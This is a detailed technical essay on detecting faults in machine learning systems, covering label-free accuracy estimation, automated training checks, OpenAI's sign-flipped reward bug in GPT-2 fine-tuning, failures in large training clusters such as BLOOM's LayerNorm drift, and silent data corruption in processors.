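The obvious remedy is to obtain some correct answers, or labels. In the refund example, labels would let the first check that Sculley and colleagues proposed find the fault at once, because the model calls 85% of requests valid when only 60% are. How soon labels arrive depends on the task. An advertising company knows within moments whether someone clicked, but a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays, and a check that needs labels would take at least that long to detect a fault.

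For tasks without a natural label, Breck and colleagues suggested that people periodically label a sample of logged requests. This works well for large failures. If the model is wrong on 25% of requests, a reviewer who knows the new refund policy and checks 20 at random has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75^20) of finding at least one error. Small declines take much more work to find. Suppose a model's error rate rises from its normal 5% to 6%. A test that catches this 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs about 3,100 reviewed requests. At two minutes each, every check takes more than 100 hours, and separate checks for each country or customer group multiply the work. Companies face the same problem with deployed language models, whose answers often take longer to judge.

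Choosing which requests to label can reduce the work. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then labelled the inputs that it most confidently identified as new. Labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs gave them a good idea of accuracy on the new data. This method helps to separate harmful from harmless shifts in the inputs, but it doesn't help in the refund example, because the new requests look exactly like the old ones and the second classifier can't learn to tell them apart.

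Human review is a reliable check on a model's outputs only if the reviewers know the right answers. A reviewer still working from the 30-day policy would approve all of the model's mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because labels take time and money to collect, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without new ones. One method, importance weighting, uses old labeled examples. If one kind of input has become twice as common, each old example of that kind counts twice, and the weighted accuracy is the estimate for the new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation methods commonly assume that P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, has not changed. In the refund example, no kind of request has become more or less common, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 100%.

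Another method estimates a model's accuracy from its average confidence. This works if the model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially when some classes are rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrects the confidence separately for each class, and reports accurate estimates under a range of shifts. A correction based on old labels would not help the refund shop, however, because the policy change does not affect the model's confidence.

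*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates error rates by using the proportions of each label in the training data as a reference. Most of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That would be accurate enough to detect the refund model's drop of 25 percentage points if the method's assumptions held, but not a rise in errors from 5% to 6%. The reference could be misleading in the refund case, because the true share of valid requests has fallen from 85% to 60%.

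Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the problem has no well-defined solution if the new data can differ from the old in arbitrary ways (*Entropic Projection Alignment*, 2026). The usual choices are *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but P(Y|X) does not, and *label shift*, in which the proportions of the labels change but the inputs within each label look the same as before. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for example, studies image classifiers under covariate shift. Assuming covariate shift is often reasonable for photographs, since a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat in a different light. It is much less safe where correct answers depend on a policy, a price or a law. The refund example violates both assumptions, and the unlabelled requests would not reveal it.

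## Checks inside the training loop, and a reward with the wrong sign (2019–2022)

Monitoring a deployed model comes too late for many training faults, because the team has already paid for the whole run. In the late 2010s, developers who wanted to catch such faults earlier mostly watched dashboards such as TensorBoard, which plot the loss and other numbers while a model trains. They had to know what a bad curve looked like, which they learned from lectures, textbooks, blog posts and forum answers. Several research groups set out to turn that knowledge into automatic checks.

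Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *TFCheck*, presented a library that applies such checks to programs written in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. One of its rules comes from Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher, who suggested that a single update should change the weights by roughly 1% of their size. TFCheck allows a wider range. For each layer, it requires

−4 < log₁₀(average size of the updates / average size of the weights) < −1

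so the average update must lie between 0.01% and 10% of the average weight. With an average weight of 0.05, an average update of 0.0005 gives −2 and passes, while 0.02 gives about −0.4 and raises an alarm. A ratio that high often means that the learning rate, the setting that scales every update, is too large. A healthy run can break the lower limit near its end, when developers deliberately shrink the learning rate to almost nothing. The tester decides in advance whether an alarm writes a warning or stops the run.

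### What sets off each check

The tools of this period had many checks in common, and each of these can also fire on a healthy run.

The check that takes the least compute looks for NaN and infinite values in the loss, gradients and weights. These values appear when a program takes the logarithm of zero, for example, or when a high learning rate makes the weights grow too large for the number format. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN can ruin the whole model within a few steps. Infinite gradients can also occur in normal training. Programs that train in 16-bit numbers often multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero. If the factor is too large and gradients become infinite, the program skips that update and lowers the factor. A monitor that halted at the first infinite gradient would stop many of these runs unnecessarily.

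Other checks compare gradients across layers. The backward pass starts at the output and multiplies in more factors at each layer, so the gradient can shrink or grow exponentially on its way to the input. One of these factors is the slope of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. For the sigmoid, an older activation function, the slope is at most 0.25. Ten sigmoid layers can shrink the gradient by a factor of about a million (0.25¹⁰) unless the weights compensate, and the layers near the input then barely learn. Large weights can make the gradient grow instead.

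In 2021, *AUTOTRAINER* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues) defined vanishing and exploding gradients numerically. The tool reports a vanishing gradient when the gradient near the input is at most a thousandth of the gradient near the output and no larger than 0.0001. It reports an exploding gradient when the gradient near the input is at least 70 times the gradient near the output, or when a NaN appears. Both alarms fire only while the model is below its target accuracy, which avoids false alarms on a model that has finished learning. The vanishing-gradient alarm could still fire on a healthy run if developers have frozen the early layers, as they often do when adapting an existing model to a new task.

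Many networks use the ReLU function instead of the sigmoid. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, and training is unlikely to revive it. A high learning rate or a large negative starting value can cause this. TFCheck stores each unit's recent outputs and warns if too many units in a layer output almost only zeros. AutoTrainer warns if at least 70% of the network's units have a zero gradient. A healthy unit can look dead in a short record, since one that responds to one example in 1,000 has a 90% chance of producing 100 zeros in a row.

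TFCheck compares weights before and after training steps to find any that do not change. This catches a layer that the programmer defined but forgot to connect. The fault is otherwise easy to miss because the other layers still learn and the loss still falls, though perhaps not as far as it should. The check also flags deliberately frozen layers and the first step of a run whose learning rate starts at zero and rises gradually.

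The loss at the very first step is one of the few numbers in training that a developer can work out beforehand. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, for which Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, give the formula

loss = −Σⱼ t(j) ln y(j)

Here y(j) is the probability that the model gives to class j, and t(j) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Only the correct class contributes, so the loss is minus the logarithm of its probability. An untrained model should give each of C classes a probability near 1/C, so its loss should be near −ln(1/C) = ln C. That is 2.30 for 10 classes and 10.82 for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

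If a program with ten classes adds up the losses of 32 examples instead of averaging them, its starting loss is about 74. Starting weights that are too large also raise the loss, because the model then makes confident guesses, most of them wrong. A healthy run starts at a loss other than ln C if the model has already had some training, or if the developer sets the starting probabilities to match known frequencies. For a fraud detector with 99% legitimate transactions, matching the frequencies gives a starting loss of about 0.06 instead of ln 2, or 0.69.

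In the last test, before the main run, the developer switches off regularisation (any technique that discourages memorising) and trains the model on a few examples of each class. Ben Braiek and Khomh took this advice from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A working program should bring the loss to about zero on so little data, and if it can't, there is no point in training for days on the full set. Wrong loss functions, unsuitable learning rates and broken updates can cause a failure. A correct program also fails if the batch contains the same input with two different answers. This is common in language modelling. If two sentences begin with "The" and continue differently, no model can predict both second words with certainty.

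Neither test is much use for detecting wrong data. If a bug gives every training image a random label, an untrained model still starts with a loss of ln C, because it assigns all labels about the same probability. A large network can also memorise a handful of random labels, so it passes the second test as well.

### What the tools did with an alarm, and how well they worked

Ben Braiek and Khomh tried TFCheck on 15 faulty programs: four real ones, seven in which other researchers had inserted a mistake, and four they wrote themselves to imitate known problems. At least one check fired on each. In three programs, the mistake was in a penalty that should have kept the weights small but instead encouraged them to grow. The updates became too large and the loss fluctuated, so two checks fired. The paper reports no tests on healthy programs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

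AutoTrainer also attempts repairs. By default, it checks the run every third iteration for five problems: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dead units, a wildly fluctuating loss and very slow progress. When it finds one, it tries a list of remedies, such as a different activation function, learning rate or optimiser, until the symptom disappears or the list ends. According to *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023), AutoTrainer continues from the current weights instead of starting again.

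Zhang and colleagues tested it on 495 models trained on six small datasets. It detected all 316 problems in the 262 faulty models, repaired 309 of them and raised no alarms on the 233 healthy models. The average accuracy of the repaired models rose from 32% to 80%. Monitoring a healthy run added about 1% to training time, while runs that needed repair took 2.2 times as long on average. *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training* extends the tool to eight problems and again reports no false alarms, on 701 models.

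I would not read too much into a perfect score, and neither should a developer with an unusual model.

Zhang and colleagues chose the default thresholds after measuring precision and recall on 100 models. If these were among the 495, the result partly reflects that tuning. The tool raised no false alarms in 233 healthy runs, but the true rate could still be about 1%. A repair can also remove a symptom while another fault remains. Six repaired models were slightly less accurate than before, mainly because of problems outside the tool's list, such as floating-point bugs.

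The same experiments showed why testing a script once is not enough. Zhang and colleagues trained one 34-layer network 100 times on handwritten digits. In 80 runs, so many units died that accuracy averaged 11%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The other 20 runs had no such problem and averaged 85%. The timing of problems also varied, so the interval between checks matters. Checking every 15 iterations instead of every 3 raised the average delay in detecting an exploding gradient from 1.4 to 13.4 iterations.

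Finding the cause of a fault is harder than detecting the fault. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, 2021) reports that its method detected faults in 34 of 40 buggy models, only two more than the best debugging method in Keras, a simpler programming interface for TensorFlow. But the new method located the bug in 21 of the models, and the Keras method in none.

*UMLAUT* (Schoop, Huang and Hartmann, 2021) leaves the repair to the developer and focuses on the error message. It attaches to a Keras program and checks both its structure and its behaviour. If the developer specifies that the model classifies images, UMLAUT checks that the inputs have the dimensions of an image and that the last layer outputs probabilities. Each message explains the problem and suggests code to fix it. In a study, 15 participants found and fixed significantly more bugs with UMLAUT than without it. The study measured how much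 the messages help people, so it gives little indication of how often the alarms are right.

Ben Braiek and Khomh's TheDeepChecker (2022) runs checks before, during and after training. Their catalogue of bugs draws on 155 reports of bugs in TensorFlow programs and includes problems with the data, such as inputs on very different scales. They tested the tool on programs with inserted faults and on 20 real buggy programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. It covered more kinds of bug than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies its rules to training logs, and detected unstable learning more accurately. Two experienced engineers also tested whether its reports led them to the actual faults.

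### A reward with the wrong sign

These tools mostly check for training that isn't working. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI caused a run to train successfully towards the opposite of the intended goal.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights in the version they used, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. No formula defines a happy continuation, so they learned one from human choices:

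1. The model writes four continuations of a passage, and a person picks the most positive and happy one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any continuation a score, r.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that continuations with high scores become more likely.

On its own, the third step ends in gibberish, because the language model finds strings of cheerful words that score well without forming sentences. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

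R = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage and y is the continuation. The model in training gives the continuation probability π(y|x), the original model gives it probability ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a continuation that has become much more likely than it was under the original model. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model has moved from the original.

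While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, since a flip of the whole formula turns the penalty into a bonus for abandoning ordinary language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two flips cancelled there. The paper does not print the resulting formula, but its description fits

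R = −r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The model now learned to write the text labellers would rate lowest, while the penalty still kept its output close to natural language. Labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, even when its tone was positive. The model therefore soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the passage it was continuing.

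The mathematics explains why the text stayed fluent. For a given β, the best possible policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β). The bug changes the exponent to −r/β. For example, using invented numbers, suppose β is 0.5 and only four continuations exist.

| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | After correct training | After training with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
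| Happy | 50% | 1 | 88% | 0.3% |
| Neutral | 49.9% | 0 | 12% | 2.2% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −5 | almost 0 | 97.5% |
| Gibberish | 1 in a trillion | −5 | almost 0 | 1 in a billion |

The explicit text and the gibberish have the same score, but the gibberish was so unlikely to begin with that it remains rare.

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They proposed a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which workers can pull to stop the production line. It would let any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong.

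### Why the checks would have passed

Ziegler and colleagues do not report running the checks described above, but it is possible to work out what each would have found:

1. *NaN and infinite values.* The negative of a finite number is finite, so the flip creates none.
2. *Vanishing or exploding gradients.* The flip mainly reverses the direction of the updates. At the first step, the model is identical to the original and the penalty is zero, so the gradient has about the same size as in the correct program. A gradient norm contains no information about direction.
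3. *Dead units.* The run started from a working model, and nothing in the flip switches units off. The model also still needed them to write fluent English.
4. *Unchanged weights.* The weights did change, or the model could not have learned its new behaviour.
5. *Starting loss.* GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its loss should have been near 10.82 at the start of its original training, long before the bug. The reward model learns to pick the best of four continuations, so its loss should start near ln 4, or 1.39 (with a minus sign that the paper's printed formula omits). A sign that flips later, when the program uses the scores, changes neither number.
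6. *Memorising a small batch.* Given a few passages, the program would have learned to raise R on them. That only shows that it can increase whatever number it receives.

Charts would not necessarily have revealed the error. A chart of R would have risen as in a successful run, though one of the unflipped score r would have fallen. In the paper's sentiment experiments, the program adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at 10, measured with natural logarithms. Over 24 tokens, that makes each token about 1.5 times as likely, on average, as under the original model. If the faulty run used the same setting, its KL divergence would also have been on target. TFCheck caught the reversed weight penalty because the weights grew out of control, but here the KL penalty kept the model within normal bounds.

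The bug was a silent error, because the code did not compute what the team had specified. But the optimiser correctly optimised for the reward it received, so no check on the optimiser alone could have distinguished the bug from a specification error.

### Reading samples during the run

Anyone who read a few continuations during the run would have noticed the problem. A program could print ten samples every few minutes and send them to a person or, overnight, to another model that could pause training. This check needs an oracle, since the reader must know what the text should be like. Ziegler and colleagues could have used, as an automatic reader, a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative text. But it measured only tone, so it might have given a high score to explicit text that sounded cheerful.

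The Andon cord also requires labellers to see what the model currently writes. In one version of the method, they rated only text from the original model, so they would have had nothing to object to. In the other version, they kept rating new output during training. Without a way to stop the run, their low ratings would have made matters worse, because they would have trained the reward model to identify bad text more precisely, and the flipped reward favoured whatever text that model scored low.

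An even quicker check could run before training. The program passes one plainly happy and one plainly miserable continuation through the code that computes the reward, and starts training only if the happy one gets the higher value. This takes seconds and needs only one pair whose ranking everyone agrees on. However, the check must use exactly the same code as the training run, and it would not detect a reward that has the right sign but encourages the wrong behaviour.

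Human readers can miss that kind of problem as well. In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with labellers rating the current output throughout. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 96% of comparisons for posts and 84% for articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, and admitted that they had failed to detect this in time. Careful readers also disagree. When two of the researchers each chose the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, so a few samples would be poor evidence of a small decline in quality.

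## Very large training runs: crashes, stalls and errors the loss did not show (2021–2025)

Researchers had tested most of these training checks on models that fit on one machine. By 2021, a single run could occupy hundreds of GPUs for months, and the operators' most frequent problem was keeping it running. Every GPU waits for the others when they exchange gradients, so one broken GPU stops them all. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs in which any single failure meant restarting the whole job and hardware problems occurred almost every week.

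Meta published an unusually full record of an early run of this size. It trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs from November 2021 to January 2022. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's records. They replaced more than 100 machines in two months, although the cluster held only 124 at a time if each had the usual eight GPUs. Because replacements far outnumbered manual restarts, the paper estimates that at least 70 more restarts happened automatically. In total, the run restarted about once every 14 hours.

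The engineers on call also kept a 114-page logbook. Lockwood estimated, from the amount of arithmetic the model needed and the speed of the GPUs, that the job was productive for only 52% to 59% of the time.

### Spikes and plateaus

Sometimes the loss rose sharply and did not come down again, even though the hardware was working. The OPT team then went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. A checkpoint saved shortly before the loss rises may already be damaged. The team had noticed that, when this problem occurred, the factor that protects small gradients in 16-bit training tended to fall towards zero and the outputs of the last layer tended to grow sharply. It therefore restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs shrank. Early in training, it also tightened *gradient clipping*, which scales down all gradients in proportion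 when their norm exceeds a limit.

Clipping does not prevent every spike. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) recounts that the loss of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, spiked about twenty times despite clipping. Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike. The cause was apparently a combination of particular batches with a particular state of the weights, rather than bad data alone. Skipping batches avoided this combination, so the engineers could continue training without understanding why it caused spikes.

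A plateau in the loss is harder to recognize than a spike. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a run of about 53 days that produced a financial language model with 50 billion weights. The program recorded the training loss every five steps, but the values fluctuated so much that the published chart shows a running average. This average covers roughly the previous 1,000 measurements, or almost two days of training, so a change of direction takes a day or more to become clear on the chart. The team also measured the loss on a separate validation set every 300 steps, or about every 2.7 hours, and those values needed no smoothing.

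After step 115,500, the validation loss was flat or rising. The team cut the learning rate by a third, then halved it at step 129,900 and again at step 137,100. It stopped training at step 146,000 and kept the weights from step 139,200, so the last two and a half days of computation contributed nothing to the final model. Continuing was not necessarily a mistake, because "the loss will fall again" is a liveness property and no single measurement could have disproved it.

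### The BLOOM-176B bug

BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM-176B in 2022. Its earlier trials with a model of 104 billion weights had faults that were plain from the loss. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* reports that training kept failing within the first few thousand steps until the team found that the starting weights were too widely spread. The main run began on 11 March, according to BigScience's announcement at the time, and soon developed a fault that the loss did not show.

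The fault depended on how the team had divided the model. According to BigScience's running notes, *tr11 176B ML*, eight copies of the model trained in parallel, each on 48 GPUs. The team split each copy's layers into 12 consecutive groups and assigned four GPUs to each group, with the large layers split between them. Splitting layers this way is called *tensor parallelism*.

Some layers, such as LayerNorm, are too small to be worth splitting. LayerNorm brings the numbers passing through the network to a standard scale, then multiplies them by learned weights. Each of the four GPUs kept a complete copy of these weights. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) explains that such copies normally stay equal because all the GPUs in the group have the same inputs to the layer and the same derivatives, and so compute the same gradients. Common training frameworks therefore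 save time by not exchanging these gradients. The copies stay equal only as long as every GPU also applies the same update.

BLOOM's optimiser came from a development branch of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for distributed training, that the library's developers had not yet merged into the main version. It was supposed to clip gradients as follows:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, 1 / gradient norm)

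Jiang and colleagues found that for layers that every GPU holds in full, such as LayerNorm, the optimiser clipped the gradients only on the first GPU. If the norm was 4, for example, every gradient should have shrunk to a quarter of its size, so the other three GPUs used LayerNorm gradients four times as large as the first GPU's. Because this factor varied with the norm, the GPUs' copies of the layers drifted apart, and nothing in the program would have brought them together again. A constant factor would have made little difference, because BLOOM's optimiser was a version of Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size.

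The loss looked normal because each GPU kept using its own copy of the LayerNorm weights, and the surrounding weights adapted to that copy. But a finished model needs a single set of LayerNorm weights, and averaging the four slightly different copies gives values that none of the surrounding weights had adapted to.

The team found the divergence by luck after about ten days, while investigating another error. Otherwise they would have found it only when they merged the parts, either after training or to move the run to a different number of GPUs. BigScience moved the run from 48 machines to 24 on 4 July, 115 days after it started, so the divergence could have gone undetected for almost four months.

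Jiang and colleagues give two accounts of the repair time. One gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair, and the other gives ten days for detection and nine more to merge the weights and limit the damage. *Sync layer norm*, a draft fix by the BigScience developer thomasw21 (2022), includes discussion from 25 March, two weeks into the run. That date fits a discovery around the tenth day and shows that the repair was not complete by the twelfth.

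The draft averaged the four copies at every forward pass. In its first version, the operation that added up the copies also overwrote the stored weights with the sum, so the stored values would have grown fourfold at each pass. thomasw21 noticed this and made the program work on a duplicate instead.

To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the original bug in a small language model, trained on program code with four-way tensor parallelism. Merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.74% after 2,000 steps and by 4.67% after 4,000. The damage grew over this short period, but two measurements on a small model are not enough to estimate how much worse BLOOM would have become. Some difference between the copies apparently remained in BLOOM too. According to the project's notes, converting a checkpoint to a new layout should change the loss very slightly, because the conversion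 averages some weights.

### Why the loss can miss an error

The loss is computed in the forward pass, so an error in the backward pass or the optimiser cannot change the loss of the same step. Training may still lower the loss in later steps, but more slowly or towards a worse model.

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a fault that the loss did not show, a rounding problem in the backward pass of the attention layers, which let a model relate different parts of a text. Replacing the faulty calculation in two layers, at two checkpoints from one run, left the loss identical to the last bit. The median gradient norm, however, fell from 36.7 to about 2.4 at the earlier checkpoint and from 5,354 to less than 20 at the later one. Monitoring the gradient norm would eventually have caught the fault, but possibly late, because the norm recorded during training had not yet exceeded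 10 at the earlier checkpoint.

The reported gradient norm can be wrong. DeepSpeed later had a bug that computed it from only one of the GPUs in a tensor-parallel group. The square of the full norm is the sum of the squares of each GPU's norm, so if four GPUs contribute equally, one of them gives √(1/4), or half, of the true norm. Developers testing the bug with four GPUs found a discrepancy of about this size. An operator would have seen a smooth, plausible curve at half the correct values, and gradient clipping, which uses the same norm, would have occurred too rarely.

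### How often large clusters fail

Errors of this kind remained hard to find, but operators became much better at handling crashes. They had to, because failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs. It reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of that run, 47 of them planned. Of the other 419, it attributed 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' memory, 54 to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites Meta's figure of 78% for the share due to hardware.

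With 16,384 GPUs, an unplanned interruption every 3.1 hours amounts to one per GPU in almost six years, so it does not imply poor equipment.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports broader data, from 778,135 training jobs over three months. It also gives Meta's interval between hardware failures as 2.78 hours, which equals the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions. The table groups the ByteDance incidents by what the operators saw.

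| What the operators saw | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error, such as a GPU error, a full disk or a network fault | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| A manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| A job that hung without an error message | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| A drop in computing efficiency | 442 | 0.8% |
| NaN values | 148 | 0.3% |

A symptom often does not reveal its cause. In one month, 62 large jobs stopped because a program tried to access memory it was not allowed to use. Engineers traced 41 of these failures to the training code and 21 to hardware or other infrastructure. NaN ("not a number") values can likewise come from bad data, a bug or a chip that miscalculates.

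### Monitoring a cluster

A typical monitoring system for a large run combines several steps:

1. *Heartbeats.* A small program on each machine regularly reports that the machine and its training process are alive. If several reports in a row are missing, the monitor treats the machine as lost. BigScience used a much slower version, a script that checked once an hour whether the BLOOM job was running or waiting in a queue. After the team got machines of its own, a waiting job was a sign of trouble, but the script still accepted it.
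2. *Error messages.* The monitor searches the logs for known errors and checks the codes that programs return when they stop. At ByteDance, this took about 60 seconds for explicit failures. Finding the faulty machine took another 2 to 15 minutes.
3. *Timeouts.* A GPU can also stop making progress without an error, leaving the others waiting for its gradients. The communication library eventually gives up, usually after 30 or 60 minutes. On 9,600 GPUs, half an hour of waiting wastes 4,800 GPU-hours. A shorter limit saves time but can abort an exchange that is merely slow.
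4. *Comparison with peers.* The machines in a run do similar work, so their network traffic and GPU activity should look alike. The monitor raises an alarm when one machine differs from the rest for some time.
5. *Isolation and restart.* The system removes the suspect machine, puts a spare in its place and resumes from a checkpoint.

Comparing machines with one another can make long timeouts unnecessary. MegaScale, an earlier ByteDance system, monitored network traffic for sudden drops, but according to Wan and colleagues people still had to find the cause. Soon afterwards, ByteDance researchers presented Minder, which compares machines automatically. They reported an average reaction time of 3.6 seconds and a precision of 90%, so about one alarm in ten was false. That is probably tolerable when the response is to swap one machine for a spare. This method cannot detect a fault that affects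 all machines equally, such as a code change that slows every GPU.

ByteRobust, the system that Wan and colleagues built, also compares what the processes are doing. When a job hangs, it collects the list of functions each process is executing. Most processes are waiting in the same exchange, and the system treats the few that are not as suspects. It then removes the whole group of machines that work closely with the suspects, including some healthy ones, because searching for the exact faulty machine would leave thousands of GPUs idle. If new code may have caused the problem, ByteRobust can restore the previous version.

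A restart loses all training done since the last checkpoint. BigScience at first saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so at full batch size a crash could lose up to eight hours of training. Each checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, so saving more often also meant deleting old checkpoints more often. ByteRobust keeps backups on other machines in the cluster and can save every step using less than 0.9% of training time.

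These improvements have increased the share of time that systems spend training. *HLAT* (2024), an account of training on Amazon's own chips, reports that the system was up 77.8% of the time in a trial without automatic recovery and 98.8% in the main run with it. ByteRobust reached 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, compared with Lockwood's figure of 52% to 59% for OPT. The operators measured their own systems and did not all define the percentage in the same way, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

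### Slow machines

A machine running at 90% of its normal speed still sends heartbeats, produces no errors and never times out, but it slows the whole run because the other machines wait for it. If one machine takes 1.1 seconds for a step that the rest finish in 1 second, a cluster of 9,600 GPUs loses as much output as if about 870 of them had been switched off.

A slow machine raises the time per step equally on all machines, so step time does not identify it. Wan and colleagues note that when efficiency drops, the measurements of computation, communication and data loading all get worse together. To find the slow machine, the monitor has to time each machine's own computation separately from its waiting. If healthy machines compute for 0.9 seconds and then exchange gradients for 0.1 seconds, but one faulty machine computes for 1.0 seconds, every step takes 1.1 seconds on all machines. The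 healthy machines spend 0.2 seconds waiting and exchanging gradients, while the faulty one spends only 0.1, so the machine that needs replacing appears to communicate fastest.

Some researchers have tried to predict failures instead of reacting to them. Fatima (2025), in *A Proactive Reliability Metric for Detecting Failures in Large Language Model Training*, combines three signals in one score:

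R = 0.10h + 0.45g + 0.70v

Here h is the rate of hardware events, g is how much the gradient norm varies between GPUs, and v is how far the validation loss departs from its recent average, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. An alarm sounds when R exceeds 0.57. In tests on four models, the score detected all the inserted faults, on average 255 steps before failure. The paper calls this a perfect result, but on one of the models the score also raised 12 false alarms in a run of 600 steps. The models had at most a billion weights and ran on eight GPUs, so the tests are weak evidence of how the score would perform on clusters a thousand times larger.

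### Recent practice

Reinforcement learning has made large runs more complicated, because some GPUs generate text while others update the weights. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that detects faults separately for each of these roles and restarts only the part that failed, keeping the text already generated. In a test with very frequent failures, the run spent 80% of its time on productive work, which the paper reports as 20% higher than with ByteRobust.

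Operators also test code changes more strictly. After a change, ByteDance's engineers may repeat several steps and check that the loss matches the earlier values bit for bit. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describes a 50-step test after each code update, in which the loss, gradient norm and memory use must exactly match their earlier values. Such a test would catch an update that introduced a clipping bug if clipping occurred within the 50 steps. It cannot catch a bug that predates the update, and it rejects harmless changes that only alter the rounding.

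Cluster monitors check that a job is alive and running at a reasonable speed. They would all have passed the BLOOM run during the ten days in which its LayerNorm copies drifted apart, because the machines were running, the exchanges finished on time, and GPUs with different copies did the same amount of work at the same speed. ByteDance's incident table has no row for a job that finishes normally with the wrong weights, since people only record faults they have noticed. Checking that the copies were equal would have caught the BLOOM fault, but not a similar bug described in *Plumbline* (2026). Training code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash summed the gradients of certain normalisation weights across eight GPUs twice, making them eight times too large while the loss continued to fall. Every GPU would have received the same wrong sum, so the copies would have stayed equal.

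## Processors that return wrong results without warning (2021–2026)

Programmers long assumed that a broken processor would crash the program or report an error, so cluster monitors and most other software don't check a working machine's arithmetic. Memory and network links carry extra bits that reveal most accidental changes, but processors have far fewer checks on their own calculations. If a defective circuit returns 54 for 7 × 8, the program continues with 54. *Silent data corruption* (SDC) is a wrong result that faulty hardware returns without any error signal.

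Two papers from 2021 showed that processors in large data centres sometimes return wrong results without warning. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few defective cores (the separate computing units inside a processor) per several thousand machines. One core made errors when it encrypted data and reversed them when it decrypted the data, so the problem appeared only when a different core read it. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Meta, then called Facebook, reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One of these computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program used such results as file sizes, and files went missing. Both companies' round figures suggest that about one machine in a thousand was affected.

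### How often it happens in training

Those were general-purpose processors. Rare defects also turn up in training runs, because these use thousands of GPUs or similar chips for months. Google's report on its Gemini models estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. Meta's report on Llama 3 attributed six of that run's 419 unplanned interruptions to silent corruption, or one every nine days on 16,384 GPUs. Meta's figure includes only corruption that interrupted the job and that engineers traced.

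*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer count from ByteDance, where a detector called Aegis ran inside training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million for Llama 3. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, close to Google's older estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss, so a team that counted only those would have expected one every seven weeks on the same cluster. The rate also fell, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second, as the operators removed faulty GPUs.

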